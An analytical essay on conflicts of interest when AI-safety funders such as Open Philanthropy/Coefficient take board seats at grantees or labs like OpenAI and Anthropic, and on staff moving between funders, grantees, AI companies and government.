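In law, a director is a member of the board, although many think tanks also use the word for the person who runs them day to day. A nonprofit's board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It approves the budget and overall strategy, and in many nonprofits it elects its own new members. The board makes these decisions by vote, so one director cannot order the staff to abandon a study. But a director can inspect the accounts, question the strategy in front of the other directors and vote against the budget. A grantmaker without a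 board seat can ask for some of the same information but has no right to it.

Directors owe the organisation legal duties, which differ in detail between countries and between US states, but the main ones are similar. The duty of care means preparing for meetings, attending them and making reasonably informed decisions. A director breaches this duty by approving a budget without reading it, but usually not by studying it and making a decision that turns out to be wrong. The duty of loyalty means putting the organisation's interests before the director's own and anyone else's, including those of the foundation that pays the director's salary. Confidentiality largely follows from loyalty, so a grantmaker who learns at a board meeting that two senior researchers are about to leave may not tell the foundation just because it would like to know.

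A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. They may close it if they think that would serve the purpose better, a question that arose in practice at OpenAI.

A board observer attends meetings but has no vote and none of a director's legal duties. An informal adviser usually doesn't attend and instead talks to the chief executive between meetings.

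| | Director | Board observer | Informal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Board papers | Sees nearly all of them | Usually sees them, but the board can hold some back | Sees what the chief executive chooses to share |
| Legal duties | Care and loyalty | Only what a written agreement requires, often confidentiality | None without an agreement |

Boards often ask observers to leave while they discuss legal advice, because an organisation can lose its right to keep that advice secret if an outsider is present. They might also ask an observer to leave before discussing how to handle the observer's employer. A director may have to leave because of a conflict of interest too, but the board needs a stronger reason to exclude a director than to exclude an observer.

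### The grant to OpenAI

The fullest public account of a funder taking a board seat concerns OpenAI, which in 2017 was still a nonprofit research lab a little over a year old. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year in general support for three years, with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

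On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) said that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" them. It did not mention any research that OpenAI had to do in return, so any change the grant made to OpenAI would have to come through Karnofsky's relations with the people there.

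Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with one of the few labs that were trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met this description. Such a lab could give safety researchers a good place to work, make concern about AI risk more respectable among other scientists, and help shape policy once transformative AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about the field and meet its leading researchers. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

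When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI, but it expected that some might come up.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-staff and other meetings, which is frequent for an outside director, since many boards meet only once a quarter. He expected to argue for alignment research wherever there was promising work to do, intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought it could introduce OpenAI to groups that worked on AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky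 and people at OpenAI.

Karnofsky's success would be hard to measure against this list. OpenAI was already doing mostly basic research, and several of its leaders cared about alignment before he arrived, so more work on either could have had other causes.

Open Philanthropy set itself some good questions about the partnership: whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two agreed about the main risks. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for good or Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. The three years ended in 2020, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of these reviews.

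### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky's share of the board's votes was largest near the beginning. When Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed four remaining directors: Karnofsky, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By 2021 there were nine, but the board also controlled more. In 2019 OpenAI had put the nonprofit's board in charge of a new company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion.

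According to Fortune (2025), Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, about a year after the grant ended. He left over a potential conflict of interest, as his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Helen Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst who had moved to CSET, joined the board that September.

Open Philanthropy's page mentions only Karnofsky and gives the funder no right to choose his successor, and Toner was no longer its employee, although the change looks like a funder handing its seat to someone it trusted. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended Toner, as a departing director might well do.

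The question came up indirectly in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which he accused them of abandoning the charity's mission. In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever about the connections between Toner and Open Philanthropy, between Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, and between Karnofsky and both the Amodei family and Anthropic. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy. Eddy did not ask in that exchange how the board had picked Toner. She seemed to be suggesting that Toner had a reason to favour a competitor.

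Other parts of Sutskever's testimony make that theory less necessary. In November 2023, Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo removed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that he thought firing him was appropriate. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, another senior executive. The complaints therefore came from people inside OpenAI who had no obvious connection to the old grant.

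Toner's vote could still have mattered. The board then had six members, and it would have split three to three if an ally of Altman's had held Toner's seat. After most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, the board reinstated Altman within days, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. This would be an extraordinary thing for the director of an ordinary company to say, but a charity's director is supposed to judge whether the organisation still serves its purpose, and Toner's answer was at least a coherent reading of that job. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer was right, but that it was definitely wrong in 2023.

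Sutskever also criticised an article that Toner published in October 2023, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, and called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Publishing analysis of AI companies was part of Toner's job at CSET, a think tank. That job was in tension with her seat on OpenAI's board, and would have been whoever funded CSET.

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported Toner's testimony that management had routinely failed to tell directors about important developments. That week, according to Piedmont Exedra, the jury heard from a former safety employee, a director who had voted to fire Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance, each of whom suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

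A director's right to information is evidently less useful when management doesn't volunteer the information and the director doesn't know what to ask for. Karnofsky may have been better informed in 2017, when OpenAI was small and he expected to be at its office every week. If so, his visits may have been as valuable to Open Philanthropy as his board vote.

### Arguments about what the seat achieved

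People who follow the funder disagree about whether the grant was one of its best or one of its worst. In the discussion under *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, judged by the good that would not have happened otherwise. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, which the funder also supported, and was writing in July 2023, four months before the board tried and failed to remove Altman.

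Critics' main complaints are that the $30 million helped OpenAI advance faster, leaving the world less time to prepare, and that the grant gave OpenAI the approval of a respected funder. They say this approval encouraged safety-minded people to work there and perhaps discouraged others from criticising it. Open Philanthropy had hoped that a leading lab would lend some respectability to safety research, but a grant can also make the lab more respectable.

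A defender of the grant who had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky answered the first complaint by arguing that OpenAI already existed and would have carried on without the grant. It would probably either have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised outside investment before 2019, or have received more from its original donors. On this view, the grant did little to speed up OpenAI and may even have slowed it by delaying its search for investors.

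One critic replied that AI research depends partly on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract a huge investment. The chance of at least one such result in n draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

A lab with $100 million from other donors can make 100 draws, which gives it a 63% chance of success. Another $30 million raises that to 73%. But if the lab can get $1 billion from other donors, its chance is already above 99.9% and the extra $30 million hardly matters. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much other money OpenAI could have raised.

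OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion, as the defender pointed out, but OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the donations. The defender also said that investors back research labs because of a good story and smaller milestones, without waiting for a spectacular success. OpenAI could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's money by turning to investors earlier, as the defender supposed, but it is harder to believe that the money made no difference.

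There is much less evidence about the benefits. The same defender said that Karnofsky had advocated for safety and governance and got the other leaders to spend time on them, but also that it is hard to prove what any one director has changed. Another participant in the debate recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement kept secret. This account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot check it. Karnofsky's attendance and arguments were probably useful, since he was one of only four directors for a time, but no public document identifies a decision that OpenAI made differently because of him.

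### Muehlhauser at Anthropic

Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board came with investments made by others, not with a grant as Karnofsky's seat had. Open Philanthropy had employed Muehlhauser since 2015, and he kept his grantmaking job there while he was a director of Anthropic. Anthropic was not a grantee, so he never had to help decide whether to renew its funding, but he did help decide who received funding to propose rules for the company.

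Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 Series A, its first large round of outside investment. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Eric Schmidt also took part. Series A shareholders had the right to elect a director. *Anthropic Observations*, an essay about the company, quotes a 2023 report saying that Muehlhauser represented them. It is unclear when he joined the board or which investors proposed him.

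*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quoted Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, as saying that Muehlhauser "holds no financial interest" in Anthropic. Moskovitz had an interest but promised to put any returns into his philanthropy. These statements address personal gain but not the duty of loyalty, which directors owe whether or not they own shares.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Muehlhauser could therefore give plenty of weight to safety as a director, but he still had to consider what was good for Anthropic, and he presumably knew some of its plans. If a think tank asked him to fund a study of whether AI developers should pay for harm their models cause even when they have taken reasonable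 care, the study might be excellent but bad for Anthropic. If he turned it down for some ordinary reason, the think tank could not tell whether his board seat had played a part.

The public evidence does not show that his seat led grantees to adopt the company's positions. In June 2023 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed government licences for AI developers, but Jason Matheny of RAND and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, recommended them. This is only one issue, and critics suspected that licences would have helped the largest companies even though Clark opposed them. Still, both men were willing to disagree publicly with a company that had their funder's lead governance grantmaker on its board.

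Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors*, he wanted to focus on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser explained that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. Some people in the AI safety community thought he had given up the more important of his two jobs. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) wished that another safety-focused director had replaced him, and had the weak impression that Open Philanthropy could have chosen one.

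If it had that power, it would not have kept it for long, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to take over Muehlhauser's seat in July. The trust's members own no shares in the company and gradually gain the right to elect most of its directors. By resigning, Muehlhauser gave up about two months of influence.

Some of the trust's members have come from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Matheny was one of the first five trustees while he ran RAND, but left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, was a trustee in 2026. A grantee's leader helping to oversee an AI company differs from a funder overseeing a grantee, but it creates a similar problem. A think tank that studies AI regulation may find it harder to persuade readers that it is independent when its chief executive helps to choose the directors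 of a company that regulation would affect.

### Seats at grantees

Ajeya Cotra's seat on the board of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, raises a more direct conflict than Muehlhauser's. Redwood's biography of Cotra listed her both as a board member and as the leader of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety, the area in which Redwood was a grantee. As a director, Cotra had a duty to help Redwood prosper, but her job at Open Philanthropy was to find the best uses for a budget from which Redwood hoped to receive money.

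Even if a colleague handled every Redwood grant, that colleague would be judging an organisation that Cotra helped to govern, and might have to tell her that it was badly run. Groups with similar projects could also reasonably wonder whether she knew too much about Redwood's plans to compare them fairly with Redwood. These concerns do not mean that Redwood received money it did not deserve. Coefficient now discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards, so new cases may be rare.

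Redwood and OpenAI both did mainly technical work. There are few documented cases of grantmakers on the boards of grantees that work mainly on AI governance. When GovAI left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit in 2021, its advisory board included Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, along with Toner and McCauley. But an advisory board of this kind does not normally hire the chief executive or approve the budget.

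The number is small partly because many governance grantees have no board of their own. CSET is part of Georgetown University, whose directors are legally responsible for it, and a $55 million grant does not give the funder a seat on the university's board. RAND has its own board, but RAND is very large, and Open Philanthropy's gifts were a small part of its budget. A new, independent nonprofit is much more likely to want a grantmaker as a director, because it needs people who understand the field and will work unpaid. The grantmaker who helped to start it may be one of the few who qualify.

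Some funders have more control than a board seat would give them. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, created the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. The institute has its own board and chooses its own research, but it is legally part of the foundation, so Nuffield's trustees are ultimately responsible for it. Nuffield therefore has more formal power over the institute than Open Philanthropy ever had over OpenAI. The relationship is also much easier to see, since anyone reading a report by the institute can find out that Nuffield is its main funder and legal parent.

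Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also co-founded, funded and joined the board of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Because he is a donor and not a foundation's employee, he does not have to explain his loyalties to an employer, but the institute's staff still have a board member whose money they might need.

### A director who knows too much

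The duties of a grantmaker and a director are usually compatible, because both want the organisation to do well. The duties conflict when one side has information that the other needs. Suppose a grantmaker sits on the board of the think tank that studies AI accidents, and a colleague at the foundation is deciding whether to recommend renewing its grant. The grantmaker has properly stayed out of that decision. At a board meeting, the chief executive reports in confidence that another donor has withdrawn. The think tank has $750,000 left and spends $250,000 a month, so it will run out of money in three months, about as long as the colleague's investigation may take.

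If the grantmaker tells the colleague, the foundation might rush through an emergency grant, or it might decide that the think tank is failing and give it nothing. Either way, the grantmaker would have broken a confidence, and the duty of loyalty does not allow a director to do that on the chance that the result will be good. But if the grantmaker says nothing, the colleague may recommend money for a two-year study by an organisation that could close before the summer. The foundation would then have good reason to be angry with an employee who knew this and didn't say so.

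Recusal stops the grantmaker from voting on the renewal or arguing for it, but the grantmaker still knows about the missing donor and still has lunch with the colleague. The best course is probably to press the chief executive to tell the foundation. The other directors have their own reasons to agree, since an application that omits a looming collapse could mislead the foundation, and they would share responsibility for it. If the board refuses, the grantmaker can resign, but the colleague would infer from a sudden resignation that something was wrong.

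Information can also leak from the foundation to the think tank. The grantmaker might hear at work that the colleague is leaning against renewal, a week before the think tank's board votes on a five-year lease. Loyalty to the think tank means warning the board, but the foundation expects its employees to keep unfinished decisions confidential. A director who didn't work at the foundation wouldn't know about the colleague's view and could vote on the lease without this conflict.

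Company law is of limited help in deciding what a grantmaker on a grantee's board may tell the foundation. Courts in Delaware, where many US companies register, have sometimes allowed a director appointed by an investor to share the company's information with that investor. A foundation owns no part of its grantee, so it has a weaker claim to such information. The grantee and the foundation could agree in writing on what a director may pass on, ideally before the grantee runs short of money.

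### Observers instead of directors

A foundation could avoid some of these difficulties by sending an observer to board meetings instead. The observer would hear the discussions and could usually join in, but would have no vote and would not owe the grantee a director's duty of loyalty.

A grantmaker who joins a board as an observer rather than a voting director may still have influence as a funder. Boards usually talk until they agree and rarely decide things by one vote, so they listen carefully to someone who will help decide next year's budget, whether or not that person can vote. In a discussion about another donor, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy tried to be cautious about its power as a funder and hesitated to be pushy about most matters. A director has less reason for such restraint, because challenging the chief executive is part of the job. An observer with the same restraint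 might speak less often, though the chief executive would probably still watch for their reaction.

The OpenAI Foundation has announced that the AI researcher Paul Christiano is a full director of the foundation and an observer on the board of the company it controls. The foundation can appoint the company's directors, so Christiano can vote on who sits on the company's board, though not on that board's decisions. He also sits on the foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices at the company. These roles give him influence beyond that of an ordinary observer, as control over a grant's renewal does for a grantmaker who observes a grantee's board.

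After Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI let Microsoft send a non-voting observer to its board. Microsoft gave up the place in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership. OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's money and computing power, so it had good reason to listen to Microsoft after the observer left.

A board vote matters more to a funder that supplies little of the budget. A foundation that provides 5% of a think tank's budget has little leverage from threatening to withdraw, but its employee on the board could cast the deciding vote on a new chief executive. Making that employee a non-voting observer would remove this power. A foundation that provides 80% would keep nearly all its influence after the same change, and its employee would no longer have a legal duty to put the think tank first.

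A grantee in that position can recover some protection by contract. The contract can bar an observer from sharing board discussions with colleagues at the foundation, and let the board exclude the observer when it discusses cash reserves or rival funders. But a new organisation with a single funder may not feel able to ask for either term.

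## Moving between funder and grantee jobs

A grantmaker who joins a grantee's board keeps their job at the foundation. Other grantmakers leave the foundation to work for an organisation it funds, and some came to the foundation from one.

In a grantee-to-funder move, someone who works for a grantee takes a job at the foundation that supports it. In a funder-to-grantee move, someone who works for a foundation takes a job at one of its grantees. A person with a dual role works for a foundation and also works for, formally advises or sits on the board of one of its grantees.

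### What people take with them

A grantmaker who used to run operations at a think tank knows how long it takes to hire a researcher and which budget lines tend to be padded. This helps the foundation ask better questions. The grantmaker also has friends at the think tank, and may judge its renewal application more kindly than a stranger's, or more harshly if the grantmaker left on bad terms.

A former grantmaker who joins a grantee knows the funder's unwritten criteria. Suppose the think tank that studies AI accidents hires one. Any applicant can read in the foundation's guidance that a proposal should explain who will use the research. The new employee also knows that the manager who approves grants dislikes conferences and always asks for the name of a government office, so the think tank drops its conference and names an office. Its plans now suit the funder better, although nobody at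 the foundation asked for a change. Former colleagues at the foundation may also take the new employee's word for things they would otherwise check.

This knowledge goes out of date after someone changes jobs, but a person in a dual role hears about new priorities as they develop. The hope of a future job can also influence people before they move, and if they never move, their biographies won't show it. A grantmaker who hopes to work at the think tank has a reason to stay on good terms with its director, and a researcher who hopes to become a grantmaker has a reason not to criticise the foundation in print.

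Critics often call such moves a revolving door, the usual term for movement between government and the industries it regulates. The comparison is only partly right. Officials have public power, so citizens can demand fair treatment from them in a way that rejected applicants cannot from a foundation. US law also bars many senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave, and no similar law applies to a grantmaker who joins a grantee. But a regulator and a company often want opposite things, while a foundation and its grantee usually have similar aims, so a grantmaker who favours a future employer is more likely to hurt rival applicants than to betray the foundation's purpose.

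### Who has moved

Official biographies and grant records document the following moves. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

| Person | Move | Date | Was the nonprofit a grantee then? | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy | 2014 | Not yet | See next row |
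| Nick Beckstead | FTX Future Fund to the Center for AI Safety | Between late 2022 and early 2025 | Yes, for at least part of that time | Chief executive, Secure AI Project |
| Luke Muehlhauser | MIRI to Open Philanthropy | 2015 | Not yet | Head of AI governance grantmaking, Coefficient |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy to CSET, after a period in Beijing | 2019 | Yes | Executive director, CSET |
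| Trevor Levin | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative to Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | Yes | Program officer, Coefficient |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy to the Carnegie Endowment | April 2024 | Unclear | Technical staff, Anthropic |
| Ryan Fugate | GovAI to Open Philanthropy | By June 2025 | Yes | Chief of staff, AI governance team |
| Luca Righetti | Open Philanthropy to GovAI | By April 2026 | Yes | Senior research fellow, GovAI |
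| Ajeya Cotra | Coefficient to METR | 2025 or 2026 | METR does not name Coefficient as a funder | Technical staff, METR |

Muehlhauser ran MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI the following year. One of Open Philanthropy's leaders, Holden Karnofsky, had published a detailed critique of MIRI in 2012, to which its staff replied, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

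Trevor Levin co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs AI safety programmes for university students, and joined Open Philanthropy in June 2023, according to Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy had given the initiative $387,741, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2026). There is no sign that the grant and the job offer affected each other, but a funder making both decisions within a few months would be wise to give them to different people. Levin later recommended a $6 million gift for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*.

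Fugate and Righetti moved between GovAI and Open Philanthropy in opposite directions. Open Philanthropy's *Ryan Fugate* lists Fugate as a former director of operations at GovAI who joined the funder in June 2025. GovAI had received $2,995,207 in general support that February, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Righetti had worked for Open Philanthropy since December 2021 and now leads a GovAI team that investigates national security risks, according to GovAI's *Luca Righetti*. Each organisation therefore has someone who knows how the other works, which may save them both time. A smaller research group without such contacts has to learn the same things by trial and error.

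Helen Toner's move from Open Philanthropy to CSET is the clearest senior move from funder to grantee. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* describes how Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy. Toner then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing, joined CSET at its founding, and became its interim head in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. Georgetown has since dropped "interim" from the title. Any knowledge Toner had of Open Philanthropy's unwritten preferences was more than six years old by the time of the interim appointment, although friendships and reputations last longer.

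In *About Me* (2025), Beckstead described managing grants at Open Philanthropy, then running the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. He later became policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.16 million in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*, but in October 2023 the funder recommended a final $1.87 million to cover about another year. Beckstead does not give the dates of his job at the center, so it is unclear whether he was already there when it lost Open Philanthropy's support.

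Cotra's move to METR may not have been from a funder to its grantee. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she led Coefficient's technical safety programme in 2024 and worked on its AI giving strategy in 2025. METR names more than a dozen funders, and Coefficient is not among them, though the list ends with "many others".

These are mostly prominent people with public biographies. Their careers are weak evidence of how often ordinary grantmakers move, since someone who leaves for a university or a bank is much less likely to attract attention.

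### Karnofsky's leave of absence

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in stages over more than a year and publicly explained each stage. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he announced that he would take leave from 8 March, for about three months and possibly longer, to try working directly on AI safety. He was joint chief executive at the time with Alexander Berger, who would run the organisation alone during the leave.

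Karnofsky gave two reasons. He was very worried that transformative AI might arrive soon, perhaps within the decade, though he did not think this was more likely than not, and he thought he might help more directly than by making grants. He also preferred building several organisations to running one indefinitely, and since 2018 had been discussing with Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz how Open Philanthropy could manage without him.

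Karnofsky's first project would be safety standards for AI companies, an early version of the if-then commitments he later defended. Companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might do so later. He wanted to help the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was already working on them. Open Philanthropy had recently awarded ARC $1.25 million over two years, and Karnofsky would stay on Open Philanthropy's payroll for at least the start of his leave.

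One reader had expected Karnofsky to achieve more by running a large funder. Moskovitz replied that Karnofsky did have a lot of leverage in that job but could apply his knowledge more directly elsewhere, and that such people were in "shockingly short supply".

Another reader, Ofer, asked how Karnofsky would handle conflicts of interest and be open about them, given that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ofer argued that companies could design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and so avoid government regulation, and that financial interests could bias someone's judgment about this without conscious dishonesty.

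Karnofsky answered that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares and none of her OpenAI shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. He regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict of interest. He might limit himself to advice without formal powers, or conclude that he could not work on standards at all. He also expected employees of AI companies, whose conflict was more direct than his, to contribute to the discussion, and thought it would be wrong to exclude them.

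This was a reasonable answer about openness, but disclosure warns other people about a bias without removing it. The exchange also left out ARC's position. Its staff would find it harder to reject advice from a leader of one of their funders than from an Anthropic employee.

Karnofsky ended his leave in July 2023 and became Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, leaving Berger as the only chief executive. According to Coefficient Giving, he did not yet want to join or start another organisation. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* listed him as an unpaid adviser while he held the strategy job. METR had begun as ARC's evaluations team, so his leave had led to his holding both roles.

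### The move to Carnegie

On 29 April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that he no longer had much to do with grantmaking, but that people were confused about this because he used to oversee it. He wanted to get away from the "power dynamics" of philanthropy. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were clearer, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company.

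Carnegie offered Karnofsky a wider audience. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, took catastrophic AI risks seriously, and its scholars knew about international affairs and were mostly outside Karnofsky's usual circle. He planned to continue his work on if-then commitments there.

Adam Scholl, a reader, objected that the conflict looked more alarming in a job that might influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether Karnofsky planned to do anything about it, such as selling shares.

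Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell or give away all her shares, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He doubted that selling them would help much, because nobody would consider him impartial about a company his wife ran. He accepted that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", but said that he would no longer control grants and that readers could judge his arguments for themselves. He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he expected nearly everything he advocated to reduce the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

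This reply is strongest on grants. Someone at a think tank could now tell Karnofsky he was wrong with less worry about the next renewal, but the separation was incomplete because he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being. His claim about the shares is harder to assess. Strict standards might slow Anthropic down, but they might also help a company that already had a safety policy, or persuade a government that a tougher law was unnecessary.

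The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace disclosed the marriage and the financial exposure in its biography of Karnofsky. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and now works on designing its responsible scaling policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* still listed him on the funder's board. If the entry was correct, an employee of an AI company was helping to oversee the largest philanthropic funder of work on governing such companies.

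Cuéllar followed a similar route. He left Carnegie in July 2026 and then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. He had served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January. Nothing suggests that his move was connected to hiring Karnofsky two years earlier, but it gives an idea of how few people hold senior jobs in the field.

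### From CSET to the White House

Critics of Open Philanthropy worry most about people who move from its grantees into government. Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021 and served in several senior technology posts until June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET.

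Buchanan worked at the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month. Taxpayers thus covered his pay during this period, although Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money.

The newspaper connected this arrangement to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested in 2021. Buchanan helped to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in a 2025 letter Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. This is weak evidence of influence, because the first controls came in October 2022, more than two years before the letter, and many people with no interest in Anthropic supported them on national security grounds.

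Senator Ted Cruz had criticised the wider practice in July 2024. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he wrote to four agencies asking whether borrowed staff were carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required more than 100 actions, and the government had reported hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the federal personnel office, so Cruz had a good point that they are hard to trace.

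In his letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cited "reasonable concerns" that borrowed AI staff were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He named Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and concluded that large technology companies were influencing policy from the inside. But his evidence about Moskovitz, who had left Facebook in 2008, was a newspaper report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in government. The letter does not name CSET, Matheny or Buchanan, and a complaint about outsiders paying officials applies poorly to Buchanan because the government repaid Georgetown.

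Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had used it to hire AI experts too. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. It added that some people think this still gives the preferences of wealthy donors a larger place in policy debates. A funder can gain influence in government by paying for the institution where an official built a reputation, without giving that official any instructions.

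Both men later took jobs outside government. Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022 (RAND, *Jason Matheny*, 2023) and still held the post in April 2026 (RAND, 2026). Open Philanthropy continued its discretionary gifts to RAND until at least May 2025, when it gave another $2.5 million, and Matheny assigned part of that sum to a new centre for China studies (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation*). He does not appear to have worked for Open Philanthropy.

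Buchanan stayed in the White House until 2025, where his last role was special adviser on AI, and is now at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. In 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported that he was advising Anthropic. That is closer to the ordinary revolving door between government and industry. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors such moves, has counted 98 former senior Biden officials who went to work for AI companies.

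### A small field and its incentives

People who defend moves between funders and grantees argue that few people know enough about AI governance to do either job well. Without these moves, funders would have to recruit grantmakers who had never done the work they were judging, and grantees could not hire people who had read hundreds of proposals and seen which ones failed. Coefficient makes part of this argument in its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which describes staff's connections to grantees as a source of both useful context and conflicts.

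This is a good argument for allowing people to move, but not for letting a grantmaker handle a grantee's renewal while hoping to work there. The shortage of experts also strengthens the incentive to favour grantees. A grantmaker who specialises in AI governance may have only a few dozen possible employers outside government and the AI companies, and may have assessed many of them for grants. Rejecting a weak proposal could offend a future boss, while approving it carries little risk for the grantmaker, especially if the results will not be clear for years.

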